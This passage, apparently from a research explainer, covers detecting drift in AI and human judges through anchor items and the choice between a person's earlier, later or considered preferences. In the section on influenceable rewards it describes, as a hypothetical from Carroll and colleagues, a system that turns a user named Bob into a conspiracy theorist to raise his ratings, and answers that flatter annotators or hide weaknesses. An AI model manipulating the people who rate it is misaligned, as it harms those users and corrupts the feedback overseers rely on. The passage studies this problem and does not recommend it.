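The software decides when the gap has moved by starting with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly betting on a change. If the judge has stayed the same, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%, however often anyone checks. One test used ten series of bets, one for each direction of change in five graded qualities, which limited the overall false-alarm rate to 10%. Running an ordinary significance test after every new observation gave false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

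A second monitor raises an alarm when the product's scores fall. If the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the software attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the change to the product. The software waits because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores and can trigger the product alarm first.

Li tested this with an instruction that made the judge stricter, using 200 anchors and scoring one after every fifth answer. The software wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a wait of 50 items, and in 10 with a wait of 300. On a second dataset, where the instruction lowered scores more, the longer wait reduced these errors from five to none. Replacing the judge with a different version of Gemini, Google's language model, produced a smaller and mostly upward shift. The software detected this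 shift in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second, but in only four of 60 on each dataset when it used 50 anchors and scored them a quarter as often.

### What carries over to people

The reasoning applies to human judges too. The research idea that scientists rated twice was in effect a set with one anchor. The anchors don't need separate labels when people are the judges, because the labels cancel out when the software compares the average gap now with the average gap at the start. An annotator's own first ratings could reveal a change in her standards, but not whether her earlier or later standard was closer to anyone else's.

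Repeating items to detect drift works less well with people than with a language model that starts afresh each time, because people remember items and are less consistent. If an annotator's ratings have a random error of 20 points, an ordinary test needs about 250 repeated items for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of five points. At one repeat for every five new items, she would have to rate 1,250 new items, and her judgements may have shifted again by then. Pooling repeats from many annotators is quicker, but it reveals only a shift they share.

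Anchors also show that the judge has changed, but not why. The reason matters little when the judge is a language model that its provider has updated. But a person's standard may have changed because of the system she is correcting, and the only way to find that out is to compare her judgements with those of people who had judged a different version.

Finally, the anchors can go out of date. If a company decides that its assistant should no longer give medical advice, a judge who applies the new rule will disagree with the anchors' old labels. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time, but somebody then has to decide that the new standard is right.

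### Earlier, later or considered judgements

Discounting older judgements favours the person's later standard. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right choice of standard depends on why the person changed. In their view, a system should follow legitimate changes, which come from reflection, experience or new values, and ignore arbitrary ones, which come from something like tiredness or wandering attention.

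The right remedy depends on why the judgements changed. Giving recent judgements more weight suits legitimate changes, and training methods that tolerate noise suit random ones. Discounting the old answers of someone who merely wavers throws away useful data, while treating a real change of mind as noise mixes the old and new standards into one the person may never have held.

Both kinds of change can produce the same choices, as with the kidney participants whose rules became simpler. The researchers see two possibilities for participants who kept using many facts and contradicting themselves. If these people had not yet formed a view, the developer should keep asking and follow the view they eventually reach. If they preferred to weigh each case afresh, the system could follow their current judgements and point out the contradictions.

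The researchers therefore want systems to collect reasons as well as choices. A developer could show an annotator her two conflicting answers when she is rested and ask which she stands by and why. Her considered answer may be better than both, and getting it takes little effort if the developer asks only about important conflicts. But asking people for reasons can change their views, and people can give plausible reasons for choices they never made. So the considered answer is a third judgement, made under better conditions, rather than a direct reading of what she wanted all along.

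### Rewarding a system for changing its judges

The choice becomes harder when the system can influence the person. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a man called Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first day's content −100. But that content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later day's content +100. His ratings therefore total −100 after one day, 0 after two and +100 after three. If days without such content score zero, a system trained to maximise his total rating over three or more days is likely to convert him, even though he would have objected at the start.

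Following his first judgements has its own problem. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the developer collected his ratings, the system would do best by keeping him that way, even if he later began to doubt them. Retraining might not help, because he would probably ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgements should count:

| What the system should satisfy | Main weakness |
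|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Her final judgement | Ignores what she wanted before the system influenced her |
| Her first judgement | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The judgements she would have reached without the system | Gives up on helping her reach better ones |
| Her judgement at each moment, provided the system does not alter how her views develop | May allow almost no action |
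| Only her immediate judgement | Rewards clickbait |
| The judgements of one chosen version of her | Somebody has to choose the version |
| All versions of her, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Often allows only inaction |

They conclude that there may be no general definition of the best behaviour when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

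A model trained on a finished dataset cannot alter the judgements in it. Son and colleagues work in this setting and treat present preferences as the ones that matter most. But the next dataset comes from people who have used the model, and discounting older judgements then favours those the model may have influenced. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per week, judgements made before the model's release have at most 7% of the total weight after a year. An answer can also influence its own rating by flattering the annotator or hiding a weakness, so Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for language models to following the final judgement.

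Another reply is to reward only short-term results. If training rewards only the results of a single conversation, a system can't learn a strategy that takes ten. This removes slow forms of influence but not quick ones, and it can hide the long-term harm of clickbait, which users eventually stop trusting. The argument about Bob also covers only what the ratings would reward. Training may not produce the behaviour that would change his mind, because the system may never try it.

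Others object that people sometimes want to be influenced, as when they use a tutor or a therapist partly to change how they think. A student may dislike her first week of exercises and later be glad of them, so her ratings could follow the same pattern as Bob's. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and say that the numbers alone may not show which kind of influence is welcome. A forum paper, *static vs dynamic alignment*, argues that a system should follow what a person wants now, not what she wanted when the developer trained it. That would allow for the student's change of mind, but it would also let the system count Bob as satisfied.

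A developer can at least estimate how people's preferences would have developed without the system by comparing its users with a randomly chosen group who have no access to it. This comparison gives only a group average, so it doesn't show how any one person's preferences would have developed, or whether a change was for the better. Leaving γ at 1 is still a choice between standards, because equal weights favour whichever standard produced the most records.
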